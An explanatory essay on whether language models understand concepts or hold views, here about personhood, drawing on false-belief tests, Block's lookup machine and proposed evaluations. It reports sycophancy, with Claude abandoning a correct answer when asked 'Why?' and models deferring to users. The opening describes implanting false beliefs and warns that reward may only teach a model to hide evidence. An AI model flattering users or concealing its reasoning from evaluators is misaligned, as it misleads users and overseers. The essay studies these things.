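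Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose further, but they warn that the model may only have learned not to mention the tag. Its silence had been some evidence that it treated the claim as its own knowledge, but became much weaker evidence once the model had been rewarded for it.

To get round this, they used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into the words it points towards. When the original model had a false claim in the tag, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained models they hardly came up, as if the claim were true. This is better evidence than the models' answers, since the researchers had not rewarded the models for what the lens shows. However, the trained models also produced fewer of these words for false claims outside the tag, so training may have made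 them less sceptical in general.

Sutradhar and Roger don't claim to have implanted beliefs about the model's own situation, such as whether it is being tested. They measured only behaviour in those cases, and a model that believed it was not being tested could behave just like one that was going along with the prompt.

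## Whether an AI system understands a concept or holds a view about persons

Two systems can give exactly the same answers even if only one of them understands the questions. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that takes every reply from a stored list of conversations. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies in character, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the user answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

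Block's imagined machine could discuss at length and with tact whether a vegetative patient is a person. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who seems like a genius until we learn how he does it.

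If Block is right, a system could reply sensibly to anything without understanding, and whether it understands depends partly on how it produces its replies. This conclusion is narrow because Block doesn't require a thinking machine to work as we do. He would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds processed information very differently from ours. He can't say what kind of processing is enough, only that his machine's processing lacks the necessary "richness". *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects even this narrow conclusion, and argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Interpretationists face an awkward choice between accepting that the machine has beliefs, since attributing beliefs to it would predict its replies well, and adding a condition about its inner processes.

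### Why an impossible machine matters less in practice

Nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. An hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, so there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence fails if an exception is even logically possible.

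An imagined machine that holds a long conversation by looking up stored replies is a good objection to defining intelligence by behaviour. But when we ask whether an actual system understands something, we want to know what is probably going on inside it, so it matters a great deal that such a machine is impossible. If no real system can hold a long conversation by looking up stored replies, then a system that holds one is doing something else. GPT-3, an early large language model, has about 175 billion weights, far too few to store the list of replies.

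Block suggests that a system could still store fewer conversations and fill the gaps with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out the word "father" and asked what else came to mind about him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

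A good conversation is overwhelming evidence that a system isn't just looking up stored replies, but much weaker evidence that it understands what it says. To learn more, we need questions on which shortcuts that don't require understanding would fail.

### False-belief stories for machines

Researchers first tried the false-belief test that psychologists give to children. In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote twelve new stories in sixteen versions each. In one story, Anna moves Sean's book from a box to a basket, either while he is away or while he watches. The model then completes a sentence such as "Sean thinks the book is in the..."

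GPT-3 favoured the right place 74.5 per cent of the time, and people got it right 82.7 per cent. The human figure leaves out nearly half the participants, mostly because they failed simple questions about where the book was. If we count everyone who named one of the two places, people scored 73.1 per cent, slightly below GPT-3. Trott's team think inattention explains this, since many of the wrong answers to the simple questions named neither place.

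In a study by Michal Kosinski, GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of forty specially written false-belief tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) puts this at about the level of six-year-old children. But Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to such stories could make GPT-3.5 fail. In a standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, and the model often still answered that she believed it contained chocolate.

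Trott and colleagues describe three ways to respond when a language model passes a test of whether it can attribute beliefs to others. The first, which they call the duck test, is to credit the model with whatever ability we would credit to a child who gave the same answers. The second is to assume in advance that no language model could attribute beliefs to anyone, perhaps because it has no body and no social life, and to conclude that a test it can pass is a bad test, even for children. Ullman takes a middle position, on which the test works for people but not for models.

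Trott's team endorse none of these. If we deny the ability in advance, no behaviour could change our minds, and there seems little reason to run the test. Ullman's position is easier to defend, and Block's machine shows why it is coherent, but the position needs evidence that models and people reach their answers differently. GPT-3.5's failure on the transparent bag task was such evidence for that model.

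### Where the tests stand now

The leading models now pass the standard false-belief stories almost every time. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. All of them got full marks on the basic stories, and only Grok 3 mini made mistakes on stories about what one character thinks another believes.

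The team also wrote new variants on Ullman's principles. The models did well on most of these but badly on two kinds. On one, GPT-5 got half marks and the others got zero, and on the other, every model got zero. In one of the failed stories, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. In its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. Presumably the flower was in plain view on the suitcase, so Adu would see it when he came in. This is slight evidence, because there were only two stories of each kind and someone could reasonably answer that Adu would glance at the chest first. But Claude seems to have responded to the familiar outline of the story rather than to what Adu can see.

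Smaller models still do much worse. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models that anyone can download, the largest with about 32 billion weights, on the 2022 stories. Only 14 responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move, and the best scored 74.5 per cent, the same as GPT-3.

A perfect score can suggest that a model works differently from people. Adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate the chance that an uninformed character will look there, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 did not show this bias. It assigned a probability of about 100 per cent to the place where the character had reason to look. It may be reasoning about beliefs more carefully than people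 do, or it may have learned the expected ending of such stories.

### Saying what someone believes and acting on it

A model that can say what a character believes may not use that knowledge when it has to act, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, designed a game to test this with 28 models. The model is one of four players in two teams. People enter and leave a room and move objects between containers, and then one player has to name what is in a container, for a point. Before that, the model can pass, or it can tell someone or ask someone what is in the container, either of which loses half a point. The model should tell its teammate what is in the container if she has a false belief about it, and pass if her belief is already true.

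Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance without written reasoning. Ackerman then compared how well a smaller group of models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, acted with how well they answered questions, again without written reasoning. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses.

| What the model has to track | Answers a question | Acts in the game | Acts, with a list of what each player knows |
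|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its teammate missed a change | 95.0 | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 99.7 | 64.3 | 97.4 |
| Whether it may have missed a change itself | 61.5 | 53.2 | 91.9 |

The second row shows the largest gap, but its first two figures aren't strictly comparable. The question was only about false beliefs, while the game mixed true and false ones, so a model that always told its teammate something would score 50 per cent. Models did often tell a teammate what she already believed, but they acted correctly when they had the list, so they hadn't simply misunderstood the rules. With written reasoning, the best models were close to perfect on all the tasks. The ten human players also did well, but they came from online groups for people interested in AI safety and were probably more attentive than most.

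Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used games in which a player does well by predicting an opponent. In one, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, and a computer program plays the employer, who decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in this game and did better than them in a version of rock-paper-scissors.

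Three other models earned much more in the employee game when the researchers told them to predict the employer's move before choosing. The higher earnings don't by themselves show that the models were thinking about the employer, because only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse than chance. Groups that changed their choice more often also tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped DeepSeek and Gemini partly by making them less repetitive.

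### Giving a definition and applying it

A model could also explain correctly what a person is and then fail to apply the explanation. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested for this kind of failure on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The researchers then asked the models to recognise, produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

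The paper gives a failure rate of 55 per cent for recognising examples, but on a scale where random guessing would score 100 per cent, so the models were wrong about 27 per cent of the time. The failure rate for producing and editing examples was 40 per cent. These are still high rates for models that can state the definition. How much they count against understanding depends on how often people make the same errors, since many people can define the sunk-cost fallacy and still fail to spot it. The models tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

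A system can also predict accurately without understanding what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position very accurately. The team then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and looked for the formula that best described its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The formula they found looked nothing like this, and it changed with the sample of solar systems.

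The experiment shows that a model can predict accurately without having learned the law behind the data. The network may still have learned something general, as Kepler did when he described the planets' orbits before anyone knew Newton's law, and its original task never required it to work out a force. The network was also small and trained only on orbits, so the result is a reason for caution about what we infer from accurate predictions, but it doesn't show what models trained on physics textbooks have learned.

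In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on an older language model's predictions about people. They argued that if GPT-4o has a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action, it should treat two situations alike when they differ only on the surface. In the first situation, a man wants fruit and can open a box beside him or walk fifty steps to a basket. In the second, he is at a film festival and can see a film that starts in five minutes or wait ninety minutes for another. Every combination of beliefs and desires about apples and oranges has a counterpart about action films and romances.

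GPT-4o's predictions resembled human judgments reasonably well in both settings, and better with the fruit. But its predictions about fruit were only loosely correlated with its predictions about films (0.48). Its inferences about what the man believed agreed fairly well across the two settings (0.78), but its inferences about what he liked hardly agreed at all (0.18). The design may explain part of this, because waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger sacrifice than walking across a room. That could explain different predictions about what he would do, but it less obviously explains why the inferred likes were so weakly correlated.

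### A model that says the patient is still a person

Suppose the son types: "My mother has been in a vegetative state for three years. Is she still a person?" The model replies that she is. At least four rival attributions would explain the answer:

- it holds a theory of personhood on which she is one;
- it reproduces what people commonly say about such patients;
- it defers to the son, who seems to hope for a yes;
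- it plays a part, such as the kind and tactful assistant that its developers trained it to be.

More than one of these could be true at once.

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe a "gaming problem" in judging whether AI systems have feelings. When an animal tends a wound or gives up food to avoid pain, we have some reason to think it feels pain. But a language model has learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of pain, so it can produce convincing signs of pain whether or not it feels anything.

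A large model may say that a vegetative patient is still a person without holding a view about persons, because its training text includes court judgments about such patients, posts by their relatives and papers by philosophers on every side. If a model with a suitable theory of persons would give this answer nine times out of ten, and a model that only reproduces common talk would give it just as often, the answer is no evidence of which kind of model we have. The same answer would be much stronger evidence of such a theory if it came from a system trained only on chess games and weather records.

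Models can also pick up human habits without being deliberately taught them. In the 2026 study of 41 models, Trott and colleagues found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to a character when the last sentence said what he "thinks" than when it said where he looks. The effect was about as large in people as in the average model. Both may have picked up the habit from the way people use the word "thinks", so this resemblance alone doesn't show that the models share our way of thinking about minds.

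### A proposal for testing the model

The four kinds of test proposed here could distinguish the rival explanations better than the son's question does. Researchers have run versions of some of them for other concepts, but apparently not for personhood. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Rival | Unfamiliar cases | The same case in new words | Decisions without the word "person" | Pressure from a user |
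|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a theory | Verdicts follow one theory | Same verdict | Decisions match the verdicts | Changes its verdict only for a relevant reason |
| Reproduces common talk | Verdicts follow the most similar familiar case | Verdict may change with the wording | Decisions follow custom, whatever the verdicts | No clear prediction |
| Defers to the user | Verdicts follow the user's apparent opinion | Same verdict unless the wording hints at an opinion | Decisions follow what the user seems to want | Gives way |
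| Plays a part | Verdicts suit the character | Same verdict while the part lasts | Decisions suit the character | Does what the character would do |

Of the four, only unfamiliar cases could show which theory a model's verdicts follow. Researchers would have to invent them, because the training text already discusses embryos, chimpanzees and brain transplants. Below are four invented cases, with each theory's verdict.

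| Case | Psychological | Biological | Relational | Soul-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man unaware since birth, fed by machines in a clinic that everyone has forgotten | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A dead grandmother whose village still gives her a vote and a place at table | No | No | Yes, if the theory allows for the dead | No |
| An unaware woman with no family, in a world where souls exist and hers has left her living body | No | Yes | No | No |
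| A machine that thinks, plans and feels pain, and that nobody knows about | Yes | Doesn't say | No | No |

Four cases are too few, because a model that answered by tossing coins would have a 5/16 (31 per cent) chance of matching one of the theories in every case. With three cases of each kind, the chance falls to 11/4,096, or less than 0.3 per cent.

If a model's verdicts on all twelve cases followed the biological theory, we could safely say that the theory fits them. That would be strong evidence that the model doesn't only repeat what people say about familiar patients. But the model might have learned from philosophers who defend the theory, and apply their arguments as a good student would in an essay, without holding the theory. Mixed verdicts wouldn't show that the model has no view about the son's mother, since someone can believe that she is a person without holding any theory.

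Rewording checks whether the verdicts depend on the case itself or on its wording. The researchers could present the man in the forgotten clinic as a nurse's report, as a legal problem and as a science-fiction story with different names and places. They would also need versions that change only one important detail, as Ullman did with the transparent bag. For example, the man might have been awake and listening for thirty years. A model with the psychological theory should change its verdict in response, while one with the biological theory should not.

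De Haan et al. and Muchovej et al. have run tests of this kind on false beliefs and on predictions about what someone will do. If a model gave the same verdict however the case was worded, the wording would not explain the verdict, but we still wouldn't know which feature of the case did. If its verdicts changed with the names and places, that would be good evidence that no theory guides them.

In the third test, the model has to make decisions without seeing the word "person". Suppose it manages the evacuation of a remote base that holds the unaware man, a dog, the thinking machine and a body awaiting burial. It is told to leave nobody behind, and it has to write a passenger list and a cargo list. The ship has room for everything, so the model doesn't have to decide whose comfort or survival matters more, which could otherwise explain its choices. For a similar reason, Ackerman used points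 to fix what each action was worth.

We would learn little from a list that puts the man among the passengers, because almost anyone would put a living human there. We would learn much more if the model listed the machine as a passenger and the man as cargo, since that goes against custom and fits the psychological theory. If the model calls the man a person but lists him as cargo, its verdict isn't guiding its decision, much as some models could state what a teammate believed without acting on it. Agreement between the verdict and the list would be weaker evidence, because the model may connect "nobody" with "person" through ordinary usage alone.

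Pressure from a user is the best test of deference. For example, one user might write that her mother is obviously still a person, and another that his brother is in denial and needs to accept that their mother has gone. If the model agrees with both, it is probably following the user. Politeness is another possible explanation, since many doctors would avoid contradicting a grieving relative, so researchers should also test the model with users who don't know the patient and have nothing at stake.

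Researchers should also vary the reasons they give when they challenge an AI system's answer. In one of de Haan and colleagues' tests, Claude answered, without writing out its reasoning, that a man who had put toys in a box labelled as containing shoes would believe the label. Asked "Why?", it replied "You're right to question this!" and switched to the correct answer. It may have reconsidered the problem, or it may have treated the question as a sign that the user disagreed. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by challenging correct answers as often as wrong ones, and by comparing the effect of a bare "Are you sure?" with that of an argument that bears on the theory.

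A model that resists pressure doesn't necessarily believe what it says, since a developer could train it to defend a fixed position on patients, much as Slocum and colleagues trained theirs to defend a false baking temperature. The tests are least useful for distinguishing a theory the model holds from a part it always plays. A character with firm biological views would pass all four tests, just as the theory predicts. Researchers could ask the questions again in other roles, and verdicts that changed with the role would belong to the character. If the verdicts never changed, an interpretationist would see no remaining difference between holding the theory and playing the part.

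Nurses, relatives and philosophy students should take the same tests, because otherwise we won't know whether a failure is specific to machines. The son might well call the man in the forgotten clinic a person one day and hesitate the next, and nobody would conclude that the son doesn't understand the word "person".
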